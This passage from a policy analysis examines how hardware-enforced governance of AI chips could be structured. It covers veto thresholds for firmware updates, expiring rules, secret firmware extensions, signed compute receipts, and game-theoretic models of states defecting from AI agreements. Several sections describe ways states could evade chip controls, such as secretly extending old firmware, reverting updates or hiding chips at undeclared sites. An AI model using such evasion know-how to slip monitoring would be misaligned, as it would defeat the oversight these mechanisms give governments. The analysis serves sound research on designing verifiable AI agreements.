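Adding approvers makes the system slower to act, while a 7-of-10 rule responds to about the same evidence as two approvers who each have a veto. Real governments would not have independent thresholds, and they may refuse for reasons unrelated to the risk. In the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024. That was the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report (2026), which describes a period of high tension among the major powers.

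The Antarctic Treaty provides evidence on delay, because any state with decision-making rights can block a measure at a meeting it attends. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) compared 366 proposals made at these meetings since 1991. States adopted 80 percent of proposed revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were proposed, but only 38 percent of proposed new arrangements. The gap was 28 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as period and subject.

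Most of the new proposals were only delayed. Among proposals for a formal measure whose outcomes could be traced, 97 percent of revisions and 83 percent of new arrangements had produced one within two meetings. These figures may make consensus look more effective than it is, because governments have little reason to submit proposals they know someone will block. Some proposals also stay blocked. In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the parties had still not agreed to it in 2026. A delay of two annual meetings may do little harm to a plan for a nature reserve, but it could make an AI restriction useless.

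Signatures may be harder to collect than consensus at an Antarctic meeting, where a proposal passes if nobody objects. A government that dislikes a proposal there, or doesn't want to endorse it in public, can let it pass by staying silent. On a flexHEG device, a missing signature counts as refusal. Designers could not easily make it count as consent instead, because a chip cannot detect a signed objection that never reached it.

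A small experiment in Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity, which gives each group a veto. Copies of GPT-4.1 represented three groups with conflicting interests. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than no deal. Unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. Most of the vetoes prevented harm but didn't lead to a better deal, even though every game included a plan that would have helped all three groups.

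In a later series, also under unanimity, the threatened party asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, but the model that chose which plan to offer put one to a vote in only six. When that model was shown how many groups each plan would help, it did so in 31. Language models choosing from a short list of options are weak evidence about governments. Still, a party that can veto a bad rule may have no power to put a good one to a vote.

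The basic configuration also makes restrictions hard to remove, because an update that loosens the rules needs every signature too. A party that signs a restriction during an emergency may be unable to remove it later, unless the restriction has an end date.

### When unanimity suits an agreement

Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off leaves out the possibility that a government will refuse to comply after losing a vote. Maggi and Morelli modeled this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003). In their model, governments vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. Supporters gain from an action and opponents lose, and no government knows in advance which side it will be on.

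If someone can enforce the results, the best rule is usually some form of majority rule. The quota should be the smallest number of supporters whose total gain at least equals the opponents' total loss. Suppose there are ten governments, and each supporter of an action gains 0.3 while each opponent loses 0.7. Seven supporters gain 2.1 in total and three opponents lose 2.1, so the quota is seven.

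Without enforcement, an outvoted government can save 0.7 by refusing to take part, but it then loses the benefits of future cooperation. If each government has an independent 70 percent chance of supporting an action, the 7-of-10 rule is worth about 0.056 per vote to the average government. By Maggi and Morelli's formula, outvoted governments will comply only if they value the next round at about 93 percent or more of the current one. A government might value the next round less because it is impatient, because it may not survive, or because votes are rare.

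Below that level, unanimity is the best rule that can last, since it never requires a government to act against its own interest. But in this example it is worth only about 0.008 per vote, less than a sixth as much as the 7-of-10 rule. Raising the quota to eight or nine would not help, because an outvoted government would still be 0.7 better off refusing.

Rivals who doubt that an agreement will last are in roughly the situation where Maggi and Morelli's model favors unanimity. But flexHEG devices would enforce the rules in hardware, so an outvoted state could not simply ignore a new ruleset. By the same reasoning, that favors majority voting.

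However, Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. The hardware would therefore bind chip importers more tightly than producers. This suggests giving vetoes to chip-producing powers and ordinary votes to everyone else, which is close to what hard bargaining would produce anyway, but it does not show that the result would be fair. The model also assumes that governments start out identical, which poorly describes the states in an AI agreement.

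### Different thresholds for different changes

Both theories support using more than one voting rule. Maggi and Morelli find that when governments are moderately patient, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for technical ones. Buchanan and Tullock recommend near-unanimity for decisions that restrict rights people already have. A new limit on chips a company has already bought seems to be such a decision.

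Petrie and Aarne apply this idea to firmware. They in effect sort updates into classes, each with its own voting threshold. In their example, an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number in a parameter file within a set range. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has an easier procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A party that wants a mutual veto would ask for unanimity on new restrictions and could accept a lower threshold for changes to those numbers.

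Suppose the rules limit the size of training runs, and six of ten votes can set the limit anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A cautious party should sign only if it could accept a limit of 10²⁵. The range also has to be fixed in absolute terms. If the majority could lower the limit by up to 20 percent at a time, ten maximum cuts would leave it at about 11 percent of its original level.

The draft superintelligence treaty instead lets the head of its technical body make certain changes immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. These changes can be to the computing thresholds, the size of the clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This reduces delay, but a party could spend a month under a restriction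 it never accepted. The article also gives council members a veto over the technical body's decisions, but doesn't specify whether they can use it during the thirty days.

### Who decides the class of a change

A chip can easily check that a number lies within a range, but a software patch is harder to classify because its code can contain a new restriction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a firmware update that could block training runs using more than 16 GPUs in parallel and prevent owners from going back to the old version. The signature check cannot distinguish a repair from a restriction, so someone has to decide beforehand which signature threshold applies.

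If a majority decides which changes count as patches, it can label a new restriction a patch and avoid the veto. If any approver can dispute the label, every approver can also veto patches.

The UN Security Council had this problem from the start. Under a formula agreed at Yalta in 1945, any of the five permanent members could block a decision unless it concerned "procedural matters", and TIME reported that the meaning of this phrase was at issue at the San Francisco conference that founded the UN. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that in the Council's early years, disagreements led to one vote on whether a matter was procedural and another on the matter itself. The permanent members had taken the position that they could veto the first vote too. One of them could therefore block a matter from being treated as procedural and then veto the proposal itself,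 a maneuver known as the double veto.

Such disputes over resolutions largely ended after 1959, once the Council had built up precedents for what counted as procedural. An AI agreement would start without any, and a patch of several thousand lines is harder to classify than a decision about where to hold a meeting.

A wary party would be safest if the lower threshold applied only to changes that the chip can classify by itself, such as numbers within a range, and all code changes required unanimity. Any single approver could then block an urgent security repair. An independent body could instead certify that patches contain no new restrictions, but that would bring back the trusted third party that flexHEG devices were meant to replace.

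Misclassifying an update can also remove a party's veto, since an update can change the list of signers. Suppose five approvers must all sign a new restriction, but any three can approve a patch. Three of them could sign a "patch" that removes the other two from the list. The rule would still require every approver to sign a new restriction, but only three would be left.

To prevent this, the designers would have to store the list of signers and the thresholds where a patch cannot alter them, and require every signer to approve any change. But then nobody could change the list if one signer lost its key or stopped responding, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts the unresponsive signer among the unsolved problems of multiparty control. The parties could add a procedure for replacing a key without its holder's consent, but the other signers could use it to take away a rival's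 veto.

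## The case for restrictions that expire

An end date can remove a restriction that a mutual veto would otherwise keep in place. If renewal requires every approver's consent, a party that regrets the restriction only has to wait for the end date and decline to renew.

Suppose two approvers adopt a restriction during an emergency and review it once a year. At each review, each independently has a 90 percent chance of still wanting it. If the restriction stays until both want it gone, it has a 99 percent chance of surviving one review and about a 95 percent chance of surviving five. If it lapses unless both renew it, those chances fall to 81 percent and about 35 percent. The main objection to sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, is that a restriction that was preventing a disaster would lapse just as easily.

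### Expiring rules and expiring permissions

In most agreements with an end date, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a prohibition expires and the restricted party regains a freedom. On an AI chip, the permission to run may expire instead. A flexHEG device may lock if its firmware expires and the owner has no replacement. A negotiator who hears that "the rules expire after three months" should therefore ask what the chip does after they expire.

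Expiry can be a strong form of control. Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a chip's periodic license expire is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. The owner controls what data reaches the chip, so they could block a shutdown command, but they cannot forge the authority's signature on a renewal.

The three main options if nobody renews are for the chip to become unrestricted, fall back on a baseline ruleset, or lock down. The choice affects every negotiation before the expiry date, because the party that would suffer least if talks failed can demand the most.

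A standard bargaining model, proposed by John Nash in 1950, can illustrate this. In its simplest form, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the value the deal adds. Suppose State A leads in AI, State B trails, and a new set of rules would be worth a combined 100 to them. They can divide that value however they like through concessions on other matters. The figures in this example are invented.

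| What happens without a deal | A without a deal | B without a deal | A with a deal | B with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Baseline ruleset | 25 | 20 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Lockdown | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Baseline ruleset, but B can evade it | 25 | 40 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Lockdown, but B can evade it | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

If restrictions end, A can walk away, so B has to make concessions to keep the restrictions in place. A lockdown removes A's advantage, since a leading developer's chips are worth nothing when they are off. It also rewards cheating more, because being able to evade the controls is worth 20 to B under a lockdown but only 10 under a baseline ruleset.

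The model assumes that each side knows what the other would lose, but B would presumably keep its evasion secret. B could still hold out for longer than A expected.

A party that fears new restrictions should therefore prefer the first default, and a party that fears uncontrolled AI should prefer the last. Agreeing on a date alone is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

### How long a term should be

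In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos presents an influential theory of why states accept agreements that expire. The theory concerns states that expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be divided. A permanent agreement could turn out to favor the other side for decades. With a limited term, states can see how the agreement works and then renegotiate the division, so a risk-averse state may sign an agreement it would otherwise have refused.

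Renegotiation takes resources, however, and results can be hard to interpret. A bad year might be due to unfair terms or bad luck. In Koremenos's model, greater uncertainty about the gains favors agreements that expire sooner, while resource-intensive renegotiation and noisy results favor agreements that last longer.

One of Koremenos's cases is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Some states giving up the right to nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to do so forever. The treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. The end date gave wary states a trial period, but no single state could use it to end the treaty.

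In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. Agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a limited duration. This is good evidence that governments use end dates to manage uncertainty, though it doesn't show that the agreements with end dates worked better.

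A simple calculation, which is not Koremenos's own model, shows the trade-off for an AI rule. Suppose the parties set a restriction at the right level, but the right level then drifts at random, so its expected squared distance from the rule grows by *v* each year. Over a term of *T* years, the average loss is *vT*/2. If each renegotiation costs *k*, the yearly cost of renegotiating is *k*/*T*. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*k*/*v*).

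With *k* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the best term is two years. It falls to one year if AI changes enough to quadruple *v*, and rises to four years if talks between hostile governments quadruple *k*. An AI agreement between rivals would probably have both problems, so the theory is a good reason to set an end date but doesn't clearly determine when it should be.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The proposed ban on selling advanced American chips to China shows how much the wording of an end date can matter. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. That version had no 18-month term and dealt with two classes of chips.

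The bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny every license to export a broad class of data-center chips to China and other "countries of concern" until 14 days after the department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have prolonged the ban by not finishing it. After the ban ended, each sale would still have needed a license, and officials would have had to send Congress the application and several certifications at least 30 days before approving the license.

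The ban on the most powerful chips, which would presumably have included Nvidia's Blackwell line, had no end date. Officials could have changed the technical definitions of both classes only from 24 months after they submitted the strategy, and only if the change did not harm national security. The bill would also have canceled existing licenses for the broad class, so a Chinese company that already had permission to buy would have lost it on the day the bill became law.

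Banks secured the act's inclusion in the Senate's annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the final package. By then the ban on Blackwell-class chips was to last at least 18 months, and Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

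A sunset clause sets the date by which a rule will end unless someone renews it, whereas a ban of "at least" 18 months sets only the earliest date it could end. Faisal used the phrase "at least" on 4 December, before the House released its text. On 9 December, the day after the release, CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, described a ban over the next 18 months. A buyer who relied on that report could expect sales to resume in mid-2028, but Faisal's wording gives no basis for that expectation. As of 9 December, the bill had not become law.

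CFi.CN also reports that the same bill would keep Chinese vehicles out of the American market until at least 2042. Carmakers could treat a ban that long as permanent. By contrast, 18 months is about the time between generations of AI chips, so a buyer who waited out the ban might want newer chips that a new ban covered.

Any decision to extend the ban would also depend on politics. The Business Times attributes lawmakers' support for the package partly to new criticism of Nvidia's chief executive and doubts about whether the company's leadership had complied with export law. A Chinese buyer cannot influence these factors, which have little to do with whether a chip is dangerous.

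### Commitments that owners place on their own chips

Hardware could make it harder both to end a restriction early and to extend it past its end date. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments, in which owners lock their own devices into a ruleset for a fixed period. The owners cannot cancel the commitment early, and they can use the devices to prove to other parties that it exists. Two rivals could each make the same commitment on condition that the other does, without creating a body that can make rules for both.

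This appeals to a party worried about future restrictions because nobody else can add a rule to its chips. It would face harsher rules only if it made a new commitment. The rival could still refuse to renew without stricter terms, but the party would know what those terms were before accepting them.

If both commitments ended on the same day, each party would have to worry that the other was about to race ahead. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing some time before the old term ends. Suppose that each term lasts 12 months from the date of signing and that renewal is due after nine:

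| Month | What happens | Both bound until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both parties make a commitment | Month 12 |
| 9 | Both renew | Month 21 |
| 18 | Renewal is due again, but B refuses | Month 21 |
| 21 | B's chips become free, and so do A's if A also held back | – |

B's refusal gives A three months of warning. That might be enough to ask for an explanation, resume a paused project or bring in other governments, but not to build a data center. If renewal were due at month six, A would get six months. But a party that wanted to leave for good reasons would then also have to wait at least six months.

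The timeline works only if A sees B's refusal before renewing. If A renews at month 18 and B then refuses, A's chips stay locked until month 30 while B's are free from month 21, leaving A alone under the restriction for nine months. Each party would therefore prefer to decide second. In principle, both could commit in advance to renewing if the other did, but Petrie and colleagues think this would be hard to build into the device.

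Their alternative is for the parties to take turns renewing their hardware in small batches. If each divides its chips into ten equal batches, A can renew one, wait for proof that B has done the same, and then renew the next. If B stops after three batches, A has renewed at most four, so at most 40 percent of A's chips are locked for the next term, compared with 30 percent of B's. This is a much smaller disadvantage for A than having every chip locked.

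Commitments of this kind are still of limited use if they cover only some data centers. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without the mechanism. A commitment adds some confidence about the near future, which proof of past compliance does not provide. That confidence is most useful if the parties can also check that no large stock of uncommitted chips exists.

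### Firmware with a limited lifetime

Under a shared ruleset, forced updates use expiry for the opposite purpose, to ensure that owners accept new rules. Aarne and Petrie give three months as a general example of how long an update lasts, but the first versions might last only one month so that repairs reach every device quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began changing so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

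The lifetime also sets how long an owner can ignore a new rule. As Petrie and Aarne explain for licenses, a device that needs a new license every three months can keep following the old rules for up to three months. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but make more work for operators, especially at secure sites with no internet connection. These sites could receive renewals through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no data could leak out through it.

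Frequent expiry also creates more occasions for negotiations to fail. Suppose the approvers have a 2 percent chance of failing to agree in time on any given renewal. With three-month lifetimes, there are four renewals a year and about an 8 percent chance of at least one failure. With one-month lifetimes, the chance is about 22 percent. If a failure means lockdown, a party should treat a short lifetime as a serious term of the agreement, particularly since each update sets its own lifetime.

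Instead of making restrictions expire, the parties could ask owners to prove which version they run and retaliate against those who do not update. Aarne and Petrie see a problem with this whether or not devices can return to old firmware. If devices can, an owner could install the update, prove it, and then secretly revert. If they cannot, a state could wait to update until everyone else had, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

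Expiry requires a clock that the owner cannot alter. Petrie and Aarne mention counting a chip's working cycles instead of real time, but warn that an operator could leave the chip idle to save up time under the old rules. Idling would not help an owner escape a binding commitment, because the chip would stay locked for longer. That owner would want to speed up the clock, so a device that supported both expiry and binding commitments would have to prevent owners from either slowing the clock or speeding it up.

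### Extensions and the hostage problem

If devices lock when their firmware expires, a mutual veto lets any approver demand concessions by refusing to sign the next update.

Aarne and Petrie's solution is to make it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. A new ruleset would still need every signature, but a smaller number of approvers could extend the existing one. The approvers would then have to decide on that number.

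With three approvers, the choices are as follows:

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to cause a lockdown | Signers needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough to keep the rules in force, neither one approver nor two working together can force concessions from the others by refusing to sign. But any one of the three can then extend the current rules forever, including restrictions adopted as temporary measures, so a party that agreed to a restriction because of its expiry date would have gained nothing.

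If an extension needs all three signatures, it is no easier to get than a new ruleset, and the hostage problem returns in full.

Requiring two approvers seems a sensible compromise, but Aarne and Petrie note that two could then make demands of the third. They would be threatening their own chips as well, which should limit how often they do it. But they might sign an extension privately and install it only on their own devices. To prevent that, the agreement would have to guarantee that every approver receives a copy of anything the others sign.

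More generally, if there are *n* approvers and an extension needs *m* signatures, then *n* − *m* + 1 refusals cause a lockdown and *m* signers can grant a secret extension. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With five approvers and a majority rule, either abuse takes three states. That is some protection, but less if three of the five are close allies.

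Aarne and Petrie also mention that some people might want a minority to have this leverage. A group of weaker states could use it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. A state that only wanted its rivals to stop could also use it.

### Secret extensions

A secret extension would let an approver agree to a new restriction without following it. Suppose version 7 of the firmware expires at the end of March, and new evidence of a danger persuades all three approvers to sign a stricter version 8. If an extension needs only one signature, one of them could also secretly extend version 7 until the end of June. It would install version 8 in the data centers that others can see and keep version 7 running elsewhere, on chips that could not detect that version 8 existed.

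Besides more signatures, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring chips to prove remotely which firmware they run, and preventing them from returning to an older version. This would expose the trick on every chip that reported. But the cheating state could move some of its chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit.

Another remedy would be for each approver to keep its private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record. Once the processor had signed version 8 for April to June, it would not sign an extension of version 7 for the same months. If the state signed the extension first, the processor would not sign version 8, and the other approvers would notice the missing signature.

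Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. A state would want a backup of its key in case the signing device broke, but two devices with the same key could sign conflicting versions unless they shared a record. Petrie and Aarne write that proving nobody signed a particular update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. The parties might also need to extend version 7 for a legitimate reason, such as a serious fault in version 8, and a strict signing device would block that too.

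Secret extensions matter to a party that fears new restrictions because they determine whether everyone faces the same rules. Such a party might accept a new limit on training if its rival had to obey it too, but it would have good reason to refuse if it suspected the rival could keep the old firmware.

### Development only by consent

The extension procedure is based on the idea that a veto over continued operation is a flaw. Aarne and Petrie also present the opposite view, that the parties should embrace the veto. Frontier AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so perhaps developers should be allowed to continue only while all major stakeholders agree. Under this view, a lockdown after failed talks is the correct result because a stakeholder no longer consents.

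The veto could work even if states rarely used it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states that are falling behind could use it to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Without that leverage, a state that expected to fall permanently behind might consider attacking while it still could. A veto on new kinds of training run would be less disruptive than a veto on computing in general, but harder to implement.

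The most practical version separates research chips from those that only run finished models. Research chips would stop unless the approvers renewed permission. The others would operate under a baseline ruleset that did not allow research, so a diplomatic quarrel would not cut off service to hospitals and businesses. But the separation would be hard to maintain, because running finished models can be part of research. A model can write code for an experiment or produce training data for its successor.

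Under this arrangement, those who want to develop AI have to keep winning agreement to continue. A sunset clause does almost the reverse, requiring those who want a restriction to keep winning agreement for it. The choice between them depends mainly on whether one thinks stopping by mistake would be worse than continuing by mistake. Under the approval arrangement, a government with a leading AI program would have to accept that any rival among the approvers could halt that program indefinitely, without breaking the agreement or giving a reason.

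## The case for verification without the power to impose rules

A rival can halt a program by withholding its signature only if the chips need that signature to run, so the surest protection is to design chips that don't need it. These chips can prove facts about their use but cannot enforce anyone's rules, and their owners decide whether to install each update. Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that this was probably the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's original vision. They would perhaps also keep binding commitments, because owners place those on themselves.

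In an agreement of this kind, states would fit guarantee processors to at least a large share of their data-center AI chips and agree on norms, such as a limit on training runs. Each state would use the chips to prove that it was complying. If one broke a norm or stopped providing proof, the others could impose sanctions, refuse to sell it chips or abandon the norms themselves.

### How a chip proves what it did

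Suppose a developer wants to show that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Petrie and colleagues describe a system of signed receipts:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip contributed to an intermediate result, such as a partly trained model.
2. It signs a receipt for that count and sends it along with the result to the next chip.
3. The next guarantee processor adds its own chip's work, keeping track of where each operation came from so that nothing counts twice.
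4. A final receipt shows only that the total is below 10²⁶.

This proof covers only one model, and the developer might have trained a larger one on the same chips. To rule that out, the developer can produce receipts for everything the data center did, including the time chips spent idle. If the data center could have done 100 units of computing in a month, and the receipts show 70 units of work and idle time equal to another 28, a secret job could have used at most two units.

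The owner always knows what it is proving and can refuse. A state could therefore agree to prove the size of its training runs without giving anyone a way to shrink them.

### Why voluntary updates mostly loosen the rules

A chip might still ship with some rules installed. Without forced updates, owners will accept only updates that leave them better off overall, so these rules form the permissive ratchet that Aarne and Petrie describe.

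Such an update can still contain a new restriction. Suppose it raises the limit on cluster size from 100 chips to 500 but makes each chip report its location. An owner who badly wants larger clusters will accept the reporting. Outsiders can also make the old version less attractive by withholding advanced models from chips that run it.

The parties could not force a new restriction or a security patch on anyone. They would have less need for new restrictions in Aarne and Petrie's scenario, where new chips start by blocking nearly all large workloads after a major incident. Later updates would add permissions, including for important work unrelated to AI. Frontier research, which the incident had paused, would gradually move to the new chips. An update could also add controlled deployment, so that a powerful model runs only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. Owners would want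 these updates because each one would unlock something the chip had blocked.

However, nobody could lower the size limit below which all training runs were allowed. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run just under that limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing. Aarne and Petrie accept this problem but point out that older chips without controls would cause it anyway.

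### A model of when cooperation holds

Without enforcement in the chip, an agreement lasts only as long as each state prefers it to a race. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a model of two rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development. Either can defect by secretly breaking the agreement, and once the other finds out, both race. The model has four quantities:

- *U*(*C*) is the value to a state of continued cooperation, which the model sets at 1.
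- *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a state values winning one and a half times as much as cooperation.
- *P*(doom) is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- *P*(*W*|*D*) is the probability that the first state to defect would win the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

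Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A defector's expected payoff is therefore *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*), and cooperation holds when this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets the value of winning, *U*(*W*), at 1.5 and *P*(doom) at 0.1. Multiplying the value of winning by the chance of avoiding doom gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cooperation holds if a first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and a small head start might then be enough to make defection worthwhile.

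The table gives the highest chance of winning at which cooperation still holds:

| Value of winning, *U*(*W*) | *P*(doom) = 0.05 | *P*(doom) = 0.1 | *P*(doom) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always holds |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

When the limit is below 0.5, an evenly matched state would defect even if its rival noticed at once. The result therefore depends heavily on *U*(*W*), and its value of 1.5 is a judgment. Aarne and Petrie estimate that *U*(*W*) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with its present position.

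Aarne and Petrie have slightly more evidence for *P*(doom). In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher without coordination and add the possibility of lesser catastrophes. But the model depends on the risk that governments perceive, which could be quite different.

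The report contains a slip in its formula for how dangerous a race must be before a state shouldn't defect even if it is sure to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/*U*(*W*), but their own condition gives 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). With *U*(*W*) = 1.5, the threshold is a 33 percent risk of catastrophe, not 67 percent, so the correction favors cooperation.

The same calculation applies to joining. A leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race and would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the other side offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The trailing state expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could probably make those concessions and still gain from the agreement.

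### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, but they expect their basic conclusions to survive a more realistic model. But if losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *P*(*W*|*D*) falls from 0.74 to 0.68 when *U*(*W*) = 1.5 and *P*(doom) = 0.1. When *U*(*W*) = 2, it falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so an evenly matched state would now defect without any head start.

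The model also treats defection as all or nothing. Real states might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to defeat the chips, and their rivals would have to decide whether that justified ending the agreement. A state caught in a small violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. A defector with a large lead could slow down to reduce the danger, which would make defection more attractive than the model implies.

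*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much gloomier result by changing what states want. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. This payoff doesn't include catastrophe. A state that pauses alone to improve safety always loses security, so both states race and spend as little as possible on safety. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the danger of the race itself can deter states. The two models differ mainly on whether that danger would deter real governments.

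### Are enforced rules less stable?

Aarne and Petrie expect a verification agreement to be more stable than one with an enforced ruleset, provided the norms would control the risks if everyone followed them. They argue that the victim of a violation can respond faster under verification alone. Suppose State A secretly begins a prohibited training run and State B detects it. B can start its own run immediately if its chips only verify, but if they enforce a shared ruleset, B must first find a way around it, as A already has. The worst case is a firmware flaw that lets A free a very large number of chips from the rules at once. If rule changes also require A's signature, A can keep B's chips restricted.

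The same freedom makes a verification agreement prone to sudden collapse. Every participant has a large stock of unrestricted chips, which it could switch to prohibited work as soon as trust failed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and expect that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. They add that this danger might discourage defection.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Let winning be worth 1.5 in both cases:

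| | First defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Enforced rules | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.08 |

Unlike the enforced agreement, the verification agreement holds by the model's test. But governments make mistakes, and if a false alarm ended either agreement, the risk of catastrophe would be three times as high under the verification agreement as under the enforced one. The model counts that risk only as a deterrent, so it makes the verification agreement look better than it is.

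Aarne and Petrie would prefer enforced rules in only one situation, where a state could gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe by breaking the rules very briefly. The other side's ability to respond would then be worthless. With nearly real-time verification, the violation might have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

### How long a rival has to respond

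A more recent model suggests that the time to respond could shrink during the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two states that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips continue to grow. The trailing state is six months behind. If it secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader's work as the gap narrows. If it waits two years, it has many more chips and needs only 5.74 months, although neither side's AI has improved during the pause.

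In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret, unanswered advance and 1.0 from an open race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the response time shrinks, the states must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either state gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so the direction of each effect is more informative than the dates.

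Gan's results support Aarne and Petrie's claim about quick responses. If the leader needs one month to restart its program, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. States that first had to free their chips from an enforced ruleset would presumably face such delays.

But Gan also finds that a greater risk of catastrophe can weaken an agreement as well as strengthen it. Aarne and Petrie assume that the victim of a violation always responds by racing. In a version of Gan's model where a race from the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and let its rival advance. Its threat to restart is then not believable, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race less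 deadly.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar problem with secrecy. They model two firms that face a shared risk of disaster once their AI progress outpaces safety. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a fixed time, and the longer that time is, the harder it gets, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

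### How much states could verify

In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic, for instance that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a facility, checked by both sides, for analyzing sensitive records privately. They expected verification for AI weapons to remain limited even after five years.

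Verification built into chips may take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. That adds up to five and a half to eight years.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model, so slow network cables can effectively prevent training but would not stop a finished model from doing research.

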